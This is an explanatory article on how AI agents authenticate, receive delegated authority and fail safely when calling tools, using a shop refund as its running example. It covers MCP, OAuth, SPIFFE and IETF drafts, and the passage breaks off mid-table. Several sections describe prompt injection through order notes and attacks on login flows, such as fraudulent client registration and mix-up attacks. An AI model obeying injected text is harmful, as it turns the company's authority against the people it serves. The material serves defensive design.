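# How AI agents authenticate, log and safely fail when they call tools

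## What happens when an AI agent calls a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes out an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model. The model itself only produces text, so if it writes that a customer should get a refund, no money moves until another program contacts a payment service. A tool call is a structured request from an agent that makes a system outside the model read, change or send something. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) count both harmless look-ups and payments as tool calls, because something has to decide whether to allow each one.

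The software around the model is called the harness. It holds the credentials, such as keys and passwords, runs the tool calls and returns the results. People often use "the agent" to mean the model and the harness together, but the distinction matters when something goes wrong, because the harness, unlike the model, is ordinary code whose behaviour can be checked.

Suppose a shop employee asks the shop's AI support agent to refund 60 euros on an order. The agent reads the order in the shop's internal database, calls an outside payment service to return the money, and emails the customer. That makes three tool calls, at least one of which reaches another company's systems.

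### One refund, step by step

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, and OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for GPT models, describe almost the same procedure for calling a tool, each in five steps.

The harness first sends the model the employee's message and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language, and a schema, which is a formal list of the tool's arguments and their types. OpenAI's software inserts these entries as text into the system message, the standing instructions in the model's input.

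The model answers with a call, which consists of a tool name and some arguments. The harness wraps these in whatever format the receiving system expects. In the format of the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for this, the refund would look roughly like this (some required metadata left out):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
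    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount_eur": 60 }
  }
}
```

The model's tool call contains no key or password, and the model doesn't need to see one. The harness looks up the credential for the payment service, attaches it to the request and sends the request. The payment service checks the credential, moves the money and replies. The harness then adds the reply to the conversation and sends the employee's message, the call and the result back to the model. The model either writes another call or answers the employee.

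According to Anthropic's guide, the model receives only a tool's schema and whatever result the harness returns, never the code behind the tool. The model's only information about the 60-euro refund is therefore text. If the payment service is down, the harness can return an error message and flag the call as failed. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a weather service is offline and Claude tells the user that it could not get the weather. If a call lacks a required argument, Claude tries two or three times with corrections before it apologises. These responses depend on the harness passing on an accurate message. Anthropic's format also allows a result with no content, and if the harness drops the error and returns an empty result, the model has no sign that the refund failed.

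Developers can also take part of the choice away from the model. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has, and gives a refund as an example. If the employee opened the order on screen before asking for the refund, the harness can supply the order number, and the refund tool needs no field for it. The model then cannot refund the wrong order, regardless of what it has read.

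Five parties take part in the refund. The employee asks for it. The company chose the model, set up the tools and obtained the credentials, and it decides which staff may issue refunds and for how much. The agent picks the action and sends it. A tool server, a program that presents a system's functions as tools, receives the call. The outside payment service returns the money. When an employee logs in to a payment website and clicks "refund", that one person wants the action, chooses it and holds the credential for it. Surapani and colleagues point out that with an agent, the user who asks, the actor that chooses, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. This separation causes most of the difficulty in securing tool calls.

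### The Model Context Protocol

A company can write its own code to connect an agent to each tool, or it can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for finding and calling tools. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client inside the harness sends one kind of message to get the list of tools and another to call one of them. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the harness runs a separate client for each server and that only the harness holds the full conversation, so the email server in the refund example cannot see what passes between the agent and the payment server.

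MCP's designers originally had in mind one AI application talking to a server program on the same machine (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). Many servers now run on the internet under other companies' control, so the protocol has changed. In the current version, dated 28 July 2026, each request is self-contained and includes the client's credential. A server may list only the tools which that credential permits. The target date for the next version is 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

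Use of the protocol has grown quickly. The project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads of its main programming kits at nearly half a billion a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gave a figure of over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly, so neither figure measures how many people or companies use the protocol.

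*Tools* (2026), the chapter of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification on tool calls, requires servers to check their inputs and control access. It only recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, set time limits on calls, and keep a log. A shop's agent could therefore comply fully with MCP while issuing refunds without asking anyone and leaving no record on the shop's side.

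### Who is calling, and may they?

Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request, and authorisation means deciding whether to allow a request from a known party. Saltzer and Schroeder made much the same distinction in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose design principles security engineers still use.

An agent can be authenticated correctly and still make a call that should not be allowed. Suppose the shop lets junior staff refund up to 50 euros, and a junior employee asks the agent to refund 60. The payment service authenticates the shop's agent, confirms that the shop may issue refunds, and pays. The refund breaks the shop's rule, but the payment service has no information about the employee or the limit, so another part of the system has to apply that rule.

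An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that a service accepts as proof that access has been granted. Its scope is the set of operations it permits, such as issuing refunds but not changing the shop's bank details. Its audience is the service it was issued for. No other service should accept it, so someone who steals a token for the email service cannot use it to move money.

MCP relies on OAuth, the existing web standard for granting limited access, according to Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST. The arrangement still depends on a person approving access in a browser. Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) lists as a priority the growing number of agents that run under their own identity with no user present.

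### Why an agent is not an ordinary program

A reviewer can read the code of a conventional refund program and list every request it could send to the payment service. Developers use an agent instead because it can choose its actions at run time, based on the tool descriptions and whatever else is in the conversation. The employee's request doesn't mention the database or the email, but the model works out that it needs them.

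An agent's unpredictability also makes permissions hard to set. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege holds that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which requires knowing in advance what the job involves. Booth and colleagues put an open question to industry about how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. The harness limits the problem, because the model can only call tools that the harness offers, and the harness can block any call before sending it.

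The text an agent reads can also change what it does. The order record may contain a note that the customer typed at checkout. The database stores this note as data, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the employee's request. If the note contains an instruction, the agent may follow it as though it came from its user, which is called prompt injection.

The underlying weakness is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write usage statistics into its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user gave the billing file's name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which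 covered that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Every check in the story worked, but the compiler, in Hardy's words, "serves two masters." It had some authority from Tymshare and some from the user, and no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy proposed that the user pass the compiler a capability instead of a bare file name. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it, and no ordinary user would have had one for the billing file.

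The shop's agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, a comparison Surapani and colleagues also make. It has the company's authority to pay out money, and it reads text from people without that authority. If a customer's note influences a refund, the payment service still receives a valid credential and a well-formed request. The agent is arguably more vulnerable than the compiler, because the compiler took the harmful file name through one known field, while an agent may take instructions from any record, email or web page it opens.

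### What "fail-safe" means

In engineering, a fail-safe system ends up in a harmless condition when part of it breaks. Saltzer and Schroeder applied a narrower form of this idea to computer security, the principle of fail-safe defaults. A system should deny access by default and list the conditions for granting it, instead of allowing access by default and listing exceptions.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for granting access only by explicit permission because people are more likely to notice when such a system makes a mistake. It tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person complains. If a system instead lists who to keep out, a mistake tends to let someone in, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that this may go unnoticed in normal use.

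The same reasoning applies when a system cannot complete a check. A system that fails closed refuses the action, and one that fails open allows it. Suppose the harness relies on a separate program to check whether the employee may refund 60 euros, and that program does not respond. If the harness fails closed, it refuses the refund, and the support desk hears about it within minutes. If it fails open, it pays this refund and every later one unchecked, perhaps until someone reviews the month's accounts.

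If a shop's refund system fails closed, an attacker who disables the limit checker can halt every refund. Saltzer and Schroeder counted such denial of use, in which an intruder stops legitimate users from working, as a kind of security violation, alongside leaking and altering information. Failing closed is usually still the better choice for payments, because the shop can pay a delayed refund tomorrow but may never recover a wrong one. For an agent that orders urgent medical supplies, failing open could well be better.

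Fail-safe defaults apply before an agent acts, when it can refuse and leave everything as it was. Once it has started to change things, the safe response may be to stop and tell someone how far it got, or to undo what it has done. Undoing an action requires a new action that reverses it, which needs a working tool and valid permission and can itself fail. Some actions cannot be undone. The agent cannot unsend the email to the customer, and taking back a mistaken refund may mean charging the customer's card again.

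Stopping partway through a task is often unsafe. Suppose the agent must also mark the order as refunded in the shop's database, so that nobody refunds it twice. If it pays first and halts before updating the database, the order still looks unpaid and the next employee may send another 60 euros. If it updates the database first and halts before paying, the customer has no refund but the shop's records show the case as closed. Completing only one step is worse than completing both or neither. A security measure can cause such a halt, for example when a token expires or an administrator withdraws the agent's access between the two steps. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the same dilemma when an owner revokes access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may "severely disrupt" the work.

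Someone then has to find out what state the shop is in. The agent's closing message is unreliable because the model wrote it from whatever text the tools returned. The shop therefore needs a separate record of which calls went out and what each service returned. Saltzer and Schroeder also had doubts about relying on records, because a clever attacker who breaks into a computer can also erase the traces.

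A well-run tool call needs a caller that the receiving service can identify and that has permission for the particular action, a reliable record of what happened, and a safe result when something breaks.

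## How does an agent identify itself to its own organisation's systems?

The refund starts with a look-up in the shop's own order database. The shop runs the database, the agent and the login server that its staff use, so it can choose how the agent proves its identity. It has four main options.

An agent can identify itself with an API key, a long random string that a service accepts from whoever presents it. Several programs often share one key. The agent can also use a service account, which is a login that a company creates for a program instead of a person. Alternatively, the harness can borrow the employee's own login, for instance by reusing a browser session, or the company can give each agent its own identity.

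| Credential | Name that reaches the database | What the shop can revoke | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | None beyond the key itself | The key, which cuts off every program that uses it | Everything the key permits, from any computer, until somebody replaces it |
| Service account | The account, but not the employee | The account, along with every agent that logs in through it | The account's full access for as long as its password or key works |
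| Employee's own login | The employee, but not the agent | The employee's session, which interrupts the employee's own work too | Everything the employee can do, often in many systems |
| Agent's own identity | The agent and, with delegation, the employee | One agent | That agent's access until the credential expires, or nothing if the thief lacks the matching private key |

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agents. The paper is draft guidance for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A key carries no information about its holder, usually stays valid for a long time and is awkward to replace. If an agent uses one to change an order record, the database's log shows the key but not which agent used it.

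Service accounts suit ordinary programs well. A nightly backup job always makes the same requests, so an administrator can grant it exactly the permissions it needs. An agent picks its requests at run time, so its account tends to collect every permission that any task might need. The account also hides which employee the agent is acting for. The database cannot tell a junior employee's request from a manager's, so it cannot apply the shop's 50-euro limit for junior staff.

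If an agent uses an employee's login, the database receives the employee's name and can apply the employee's limits, but it records the agent's mistakes as the employee's. The agent can also open everything else the employee can, which may include payslips and personnel files.

Shared credentials persist partly because of how companies divide up work. Carleton (2026), an engineer at Anthropic, points out in the exploratory proposal *Workload Authorization Grant* that the person who sets up a team's agent typically lacks the authority to issue credentials for the systems it will use. Companies therefore skip separate credentials, and all the agents in an installation end up sharing one. Surapani and colleagues describe a further problem, the "shadow agent", which someone has connected to company systems without registering it. They recommend making registration easier than bypassing it, because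 heavy approval procedures encourage shadow agents.

### Workload identity

An agent is what engineers call a workload, a program running for a particular purpose. It proves its identity with credentials, but if it needs a secret to collect them, somebody has to store that secret where the agent can read it, and an intruder on the same machine may be able to read it too.

With workload identity, a program doesn't need a stored secret because it relies on the platform that started it, such as the operating system or cloud service, to identify it. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2025) describes how programs on cloud platforms already obtain credentials this way. The standard example is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which has an open implementation named SPIRE.

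An administrator first registers the support agent by listing facts that identify it, such as the software package it runs from and the system account it runs under. The administrator also assigns it a name, such as `spiffe://shop.example/agent/support`. The agent starts without a password or key. Its harness requests an identity from a small helper program on the same machine. The helper looks up which program made the request and compares the platform's information about that program with the registered facts.

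If they match, the harness receives a credential, a signed document containing the agent's name and an expiry time. The database can check the signature without contacting anyone, because it already has the issuer's public key. Shortly before the credential expires, the harness requests a new one and the helper repeats the checks. If someone has altered an agent's software, the agent may fail the checks and receive no credential.

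Short lifetimes also simplify revocation. To retire an agent, the shop stops issuing credentials to it, and any it still holds soon expire. In Carleton's design, the agent exchanges a signed statement from its platform for an access token, and the example statement is valid for five minutes. The agent's remaining access lasts at most as long as the lifetime of that statement plus that of any access token already issued. Carleton notes that there is not yet a signal to notify other systems that an agent has been permanently retired, so they may keep its permissions on file indefinitely.

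A workload identity shows which program is running, but not why it is making a request. An agent that follows an instruction hidden in an order note still has the same name and valid credential. The name can also stay the same when the agent becomes able to do more. If the shop adds an email tool to an agent that it approved only for reading orders, the agent can now send order data out of the company, even though no code has changed. Surapani and colleagues recommend approving an agent again whenever it gains a tool or a tool's description changes.

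### Making a stolen credential useless

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Copies turn up in log files and crash reports. A short lifetime limits the damage, but a thief's program needs only seconds to use a stolen token.

Binding the credential to a private key makes a stolen copy mostly useless. The harness holds a private key, which it never sends anywhere, and a mathematically linked public key. The credential contains the public key or a fingerprint of it. The harness creates a signature with the private key, and the database checks it against the public key. A thief who copies the credential from a log cannot produce the signature, so the database refuses the request.

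A database can check an agent's identity when the two connect, using mutual TLS, a version of ordinary web encryption in which both sides present certificates. This works well when the connection is direct. But many companies route traffic through a proxy that ends one encrypted connection and opens another, so the database receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's.

The harness can instead sign each request. The signed part of a Workload Proof Token, a format that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, includes the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the agent's credential. The token passes through proxies intact. An eavesdropper could still capture the whole signed request and resend it, so the recipient has to check the expiry time and reject numbers it has already seen.

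Replies need protection as well. IETF minutes from July 2026 describe how an attacker could attach a correctly signed reply to a different request. In the shop, an old reply showing the order as not refunded could lead the agent to refund it twice. The engineers' fix is to copy a random value from the request into the signature on the reply.

Key binding does not protect against an attacker who controls the agent's machine and can make it sign things. Special hardware can stop the attacker from copying the key, but not from using it on that machine. One of SPIFFE's three credential formats lacks key binding altogether because it is a short-lived bearer token.

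Adoption on the public internet is low. In August 2026, API Evangelist, a site that catalogues programming interfaces, found only thirteen providers whose published descriptions mentioned mutual TLS. It also noted that workload identity is mostly used inside companies' private networks, where a public scan cannot find it.

### Acting for an employee

The agent now has its own identity, but the database still has no information about the employee. Delegation, in which a person passes limited authority to an agent, supplies that information. The usual method is OAuth token exchange, standardised as RFC 8693.

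The harness sends the shop's login server two tokens. The subject token shows that the employee has logged in, and the actor token shows which agent is asking. The login server checks both, applies the shop's rules and issues a new token for the database. For the refund, its contents (called claims) could look like this, with the token's own serial number left out:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
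  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "sub": "employee-417",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/agent/support" },
  "client_id": "spiffe://shop.example/agent/support",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "order",
      "identifier": "A-1042",
      "actions": ["read", "mark_refunded"]
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-support-agent-key" },
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100
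}
```

The login server issued the token (`iss`), and only the order database should accept it (`aud`). The subject (`sub`) is the employee, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The `cnf` claim ties the token to the agent's private key. The last two numbers are times in seconds, five minutes apart.

Without the `act` and `client_id` claims, the token would name only the employee, and the database could not distinguish the agent from the employee, just as with a borrowed login. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation.

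An ordinary OAuth scope such as `orders.read` would give the agent access to every order in the database. The `authorization_details` claim, which comes from an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, limits the token to two operations on one order. The harness, not the model, should supply the order number, because a wrong number would give the agent access to the wrong order.

### Adding a sub-agent

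Suppose the support agent hands the look-up to a second agent that specialises in reading order histories. The easy way to give the second agent access is to let it use the support agent's credentials. At the IETF's July meeting, Karthik Rampalli said that every request then appears to come from the first agent, whichever one sent it. Another participant asked how agents could share a credential if each use requires a private key. The agents would have to either share the key too or have the first agent sign everything.

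A second token exchange avoids the sharing. The support agent's token becomes the subject token, the sub-agent's own credential becomes the actor token, and the login server issues this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "sub": "employee-417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/agent/lookup",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/agent/support" }
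  },
  "client_id": "spiffe://shop.example/agent/lookup",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "order",
      "identifier": "A-1042",
      "actions": ["read"]
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-lookup-agent-key" },
  "iat": 1796464830,
  "exp": 1796464890
}
```

The employee may be able to edit any order all day. The support agent can read one order and mark it as refunded, for five minutes. The look-up agent can only read that order, for one minute. If a malicious note in the order takes over the look-up agent, that agent cannot change the record. However, it can still pass the malicious text back to the support agent, which can mark the order as refunded.

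RFC 8693 leaves the login server to set what each new token permits, so a carelessly configured server could give the look-up agent all the support agent's permissions. Surapani and colleagues call the general problem authority drift, where permission at the end of a chain is broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than what the person granted at the start.

Agents can also narrow a token's permissions themselves if the token is a macaroon, which lets any holder add restrictions such as a time limit or a single permitted recipient. The support agent could add "read only" and pass the token on without contacting the login server, but the database has to be able to interpret every restriction.

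The nested `act` claim records the chain of actors, but RFC 8693 requires the database to base its decision on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. A shop that wants to refuse requests that passed through a particular agent would have to apply that rule at the login server.

Tokens can also leak after they reach the right system. An order database may consist of several services, and if the first one forwards the agent's token to the rest, each becomes another place to steal it from. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the agent's token on arrival for a transaction token, which covers one transaction with fixed details, so someone who finds a transaction token for a 60-euro refund cannot use it to request 600 euros.

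### The IETF draft

Most of these pieces existed before anyone connected language models to tools. Kasselman and colleagues aim to show how they fit together without defining a new protocol. Their framework, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), treats an agent as a workload. Every agent must have exactly one identifier and a credential cryptographically tied to that identifier, and the language model must never have access to any credential. Access tokens identify the agent in `client_id` and the user in `sub`.

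The six authors work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other security and identity companies. Kasselman is also one of the two chairs of WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), the IETF working group that took up the draft. Version 03, dated 6 July 2026, was the last under the original name. By 9 September the group had adopted the draft under the new name `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a great deal before publication.

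An employee's request arrives in ordinary language, and someone or something has to turn "refund this order" into a list of permissions. Version 03 of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues covers how to carry a permission, but it leaves out how to work out which permissions a request needs and what format a company's access rules should take.

Approval partway through a task is also unsettled. If the employee clicks "yes" in the agent's own chat window, the draft does not count the click as authorisation, and the login server has to issue a matching grant. But the protocol the draft suggests for this lets only the agent's side start the exchange, and the draft says it is a poor fit for mid-task approvals.

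Identifying agents in a chain also needs more work. The `client_id` claim holds one name, so when the look-up agent gets its own token, the support agent's name is lost unless another claim preserves it. In the IETF chat log of a June meeting, Kasselman suggested that the `act` claim might help fill a gap. Version 03, which came a month later, doesn't explain how to use it.

At the same meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported taking on the work but said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards", according to IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026). Sheffer worried that a reader could not tell whether a company needs both WIMSE's tools and OAuth, or whether one would be enough for calls that never leave its network.

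Several items on the list are unfinished. The work programme in IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* set March 2025 as the date for submitting a token format. IETF slides from July 2026 showed the group's credential format still in last call, the final round of comments within a working group. SPIFFE and core OAuth are more mature, and a shop could build the refund example with them today.

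### NIST's questions

NIST asked industry about the same problem in a concept paper by Booth and colleagues, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. The paper asks what information an agent's identity must include and whether that identity should be fixed or change with each task. It asks what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. It also asks how to handle an agent acting on someone's behalf, and how to tie the agent's identity to a human's when a person has to approve an action.

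AIMS answers some of these questions. The agent's identifier stays fixed, while the token carries task-specific details. Strong authentication means short-lived credentials with proof that the agent holds a private key. AIMS gives much less guidance on human approval.

NIST's list of candidate standards is consistent with AIMS. It includes OAuth, SPIFFE, MCP and SCIM, which is a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems. Booth and colleagues limit the first project to agents inside companies and exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

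The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session scheduled for 10 November. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, described a planned project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to demonstrate how agents can be identified, authenticated and authorised. The centre's projects normally produce a practice guide with a working example that companies can copy.

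### Do agents need a new identity system?

One argument for using existing standards is that an agent is software, and companies have spent years learning how to identify software. Lombardo argues in *Assembly Required* that the identity community already has well-tested tools in use at enormous scale, while each new proposal for agents starts from scratch. The designers of a new protocol would have to rediscover attacks that OAuth's designers have already encountered. They would also need every database and login server to support it, whereas the existing standards are already in place.

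An agent built for one company's systems may be unable to identify itself to another's if vendors adopt different draft standards, and there are many to choose from. According to the minutes of a June 2026 meeting of the IETF's OAuth group, one participant had asked Claude to find every draft on agents and delegation, and it found 32 from the previous six months. Seven of those were on the mechanics of delegation alone.

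Critics of this approach dispute that an agent is just another workload. One harness may run dozens of agents inside a single program, and the platform can confirm the identity of only the program. At the July meeting, one participant opposed adopting AIMS for now, arguing that it conflated definitions, and another did not believe that all agents are workloads. Carleton accepts AIMS as a base and proposes to identify agents that share a program by having the company hosting them, which can tell them apart, sign a statement for each one.

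OAuth was built to express that a program may read some files or send email. Surapani and colleagues argue that an agent's permission should depend on the task a person approved, and that no widely adopted vocabulary describes such a task in a form a database could enforce. More precise tokens do not solve this, because somebody still has to decide that "sort out this customer's complaint" includes a refund but not a change of address.

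Delegation between companies is harder still. The IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual submission to the WIMSE group, finds current mechanisms inadequate when agents repeatedly pass authority across company boundaries. It examines whether a company at the end of such a chain can establish, without contacting the company where the chain began, which program is acting, with what authority, through how many intermediaries and for which person.

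Some researchers propose that agents identify themselves with decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, which would let an agent carry signed statements about itself that any company could check. Surapani and colleagues consider these promising but immature, because companies have not yet agreed on whose statements to trust or how to withdraw one.

The two camps are closer than they appear. Kasselman and colleagues accept that there are gaps and want to fill them one at a time, and many of the newer proposals build on OAuth or WIMSE. Both camps also argue from design, and neither has measured how its approach performs with real agents.

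For the shop's own database, the argument for existing standards is much stronger than the opposing argument. Both tokens above use only claims that published OAuth and related standards already define, and the shop can decide what "mark_refunded" means because it runs every system involved. The shop doesn't control the payment service, which belongs to another company and has its own login server, its own permissions and no record of employee 417.

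## How does an agent get access to a third-party service?

Only the payment company's login server can issue tokens for the payment service, and somebody with an account there has to approve the agent's access. MCP handles this with OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of OAuth.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure in the July 2026 version, which is still the current one.

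Suppose the payment company runs an MCP server at `mcp.pay.example` and a login server at `login.pay.example`, and employee 417 has a staff account with it.

### Getting a token for the payment service

The harness begins by sending a request without a token, and the MCP server refuses it:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.pay.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
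  scope="refunds:create"
```

The refusal contains the scope that the request needs and the address of a public file about the server. The harness fetches this file, which names the login server to use. It then fetches a similar file from the login server, which lists the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens. Nobody has to program these addresses into the harness beforehand.

The login server's file must also list support for PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), or the harness has to stop. For PKCE, the harness generates a long random string called the verifier, keeps it secret, and computes a challenge from it:

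```
challenge = BASE64URL( SHA-256( verifier ) )
```

SHA-256 is a hash function, so anyone can compute the challenge from the verifier, but recovering the verifier from the challenge is infeasible. BASE64URL only rewrites the hash in characters that are safe in a web address.

Next, the harness opens the login page in the employee's browser with these values attached:

```
response_type         = code
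client_id             = https://shop.example/agent/client.json
redirect_uri          = https://shop.example/agent/callback
scope                 = refunds:create
resource              = https://mcp.pay.example
state                 = (a random value)
code_challenge        = (the challenge)
code_challenge_method = S256
```

The employee logs in with the payment company and chooses whether to let the shop's support agent create refunds. If the employee agrees, the login server sends the browser back to the callback address (`redirect_uri`) with a one-time code, the `state` value and usually the login server's name, `iss`. The harness checks that `state` is unchanged, so that nobody can substitute a code from a different login. It also checks that `iss` matches the expected name.

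The harness now contacts the login server directly and sends the code, the verifier and the `resource` value. The login server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge it received earlier. If they match, it issues an access token, and the harness can finally make the call:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.pay.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
Mcp-Method: tools/call
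Mcp-Name: create_refund
```

The token always goes in this header, because putting it in the web address would leave copies in logs. The login server may also issue a refresh token, which the harness can exchange for new access tokens without asking the employee again.

If the agent later needs to look up an old payment but its token covers only refunds, the MCP server should refuse the request with a `403` and name the missing scope. The harness then goes back to the login server and requests the old and new scopes together, because a token for the new scope alone could not create refunds.

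### Identifying an agent the service has never met

A login server must identify the program requesting access. Traditionally, the developer registers the program beforehand and receives a client ID. The shop could do this with the payment company, and Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) directs clients to use an existing registration before trying other methods.

Having developers register their client with each server in advance doesn't work for MCP in general, because a user may want to connect the client to a server that its developer has never heard of and that may not have existed when the client shipped (Carleton and Parecki, 2025, *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*).

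MCP's earlier solution was dynamic client registration, in which the program sends its name and callback address to the login server and immediately gets a client ID. The login server can't verify the name or the address, and its list of registrations grows without limit.

An attacker can exploit this by registering a program with a familiar name and the attacker's own callback address, then sending the employee a login link. The link leads to the payment company's real login page. If the employee approves, the code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login and therefore has the verifier.

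Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 live servers that offered dynamic registration. On 114 of them, an anonymous stranger could register any callback address. Open registration is more or less meant to accept unknown programs, so I would read this as a weakness in the method itself rather than 114 separate programming errors.

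The replacement is the client ID metadata document. The client ID becomes a web address, and at that address the client's developer publishes a short file:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://shop.example/agent/client.json",
  "client_name": "Shop support agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://shop.example/agent/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  "response_types": ["code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "private_key_jwt",
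  "jwks_uri": "https://shop.example/agent/keys.json"
}
```

The login server fetches the file and checks that the ID inside matches the file's address exactly and that the callback address is on the list. If an attacker presents the shop's client ID, the code will still go to `shop.example`. If the optional last two lines are included, the login server expects a signature made with the agent's private key when the harness collects its token.

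An attacker can also publish a file on their own domain and call the program "Shop support agent". The login server must therefore show the employee the callback's hostname, and it may refuse domains it doesn't trust. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, 72 of the 119 servers did not show the callback address.

Metadata documents protect desktop programs less well because these programs usually have a callback address on the user's computer. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge that a malicious program on the same machine can present the real program's client ID and listen on the same port. The user then sees the real program's name on the consent page. The shop's agent avoids this problem because its callback address is on the shop's web server.

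Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists dynamic registration as deprecated since the July version. At least twelve months must pass before any deprecated feature can be removed. Clients may still use dynamic registration when a login server supports nothing newer.

### Which attacks the other checks block

PKCE protects the code as it passes through the browser, where another program or a log might capture it. A thief who has the code but not the verifier cannot get a token. MCP requires clients to use PKCE, but only the login server can enforce it. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, 81 of the 119 servers accepted logins with no challenge or with the "plain" variant, in which the challenge is simply the verifier. Any client whose developer forgot PKCE would have worked on those servers without protection.

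The `resource` value protects against a dishonest tool server. Suppose the shop tries a stock-photo tool whose public file lists `login.pay.example` as its login server. The employee logs in at the real payment company, and the harness sends the resulting token to the photo tool. The tool's operator could then try to issue refunds with that token.

But the harness asked for a token for the photo tool's address, and the login server wrote that address into the token as its audience. The payment company's MCP server must check the audience, so it rejects the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that binding a token to its audience works only when the login server supports it, although clients must send the `resource` value regardless.

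The issuer check blocks a mix-up attack. This time the photo tool has its own login server, and both are dishonest. The harness starts a login at that server, which forwards the browser to the payment company's real login page. The employee approves, and the payment company sends a code to the harness.

The harness compares `iss` with the name it recorded at the start, and the two must match exactly, including capital letters and trailing slashes. Here it finds the payment company's name instead of the photo tool's, so it discards the code. Without this check, the harness would have no sign that the code came from a different login server. It would send the code and the verifier to the photo tool's operator, who could exchange them for a payment token.

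A gap remains because the harness may proceed if a login server has never advertised support for `iss` and doesn't send it. A later version of Model Context Protocol is expected to make `iss` mandatory for login servers.

A related rule ties client credentials to one issuer. Suppose the shop registered in advance and received a client secret from the payment company, and the MCP server's public file later names a different login server. If the harness sent the old secret there, whoever runs the new login server could pose as the shop's agent at the old one. To prevent this, the harness must store each credential under the name of the login server that issued it and register again when that server changes. A metadata document doesn't have this problem because its address is public and works everywhere.

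Discovery is also risky because the harness fetches addresses supplied by a server that may be malicious. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of a malicious server that supplies `169.254.169.254`, the internal address where large cloud platforms provide credentials to their own machines. A harness that doesn't check the address could fetch those credentials and leak them in an error message. Harnesses that run on servers should refuse to fetch private network addresses, and so should login servers that fetch metadata documents.

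### Why a tool server must not pass a token on

Now suppose the payment company has no MCP server, only an ordinary programming interface (API) at `api.pay.example`. Another company, RefundTools, runs an MCP server that presents this API as tools. The harness could get a token for the payment API and give it to RefundTools, which would forward it unchanged. MCP forbids this practice, which is called token passthrough.

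If RefundTools caps refunds at 100 euros and allows ten a minute, anyone holding the payment token can bypass both limits by calling the payment API directly. The payment company may also log requests from RefundTools as coming from the shop's agent, so an investigator could start with the wrong system. And if other services accept the same token, a break-in at RefundTools exposes them too.

MCP requires a separate token for each step:

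| Request | Audience of its token | Who holds the token |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's agent to RefundTools | `https://mcp.refunds.example` | The shop's harness |
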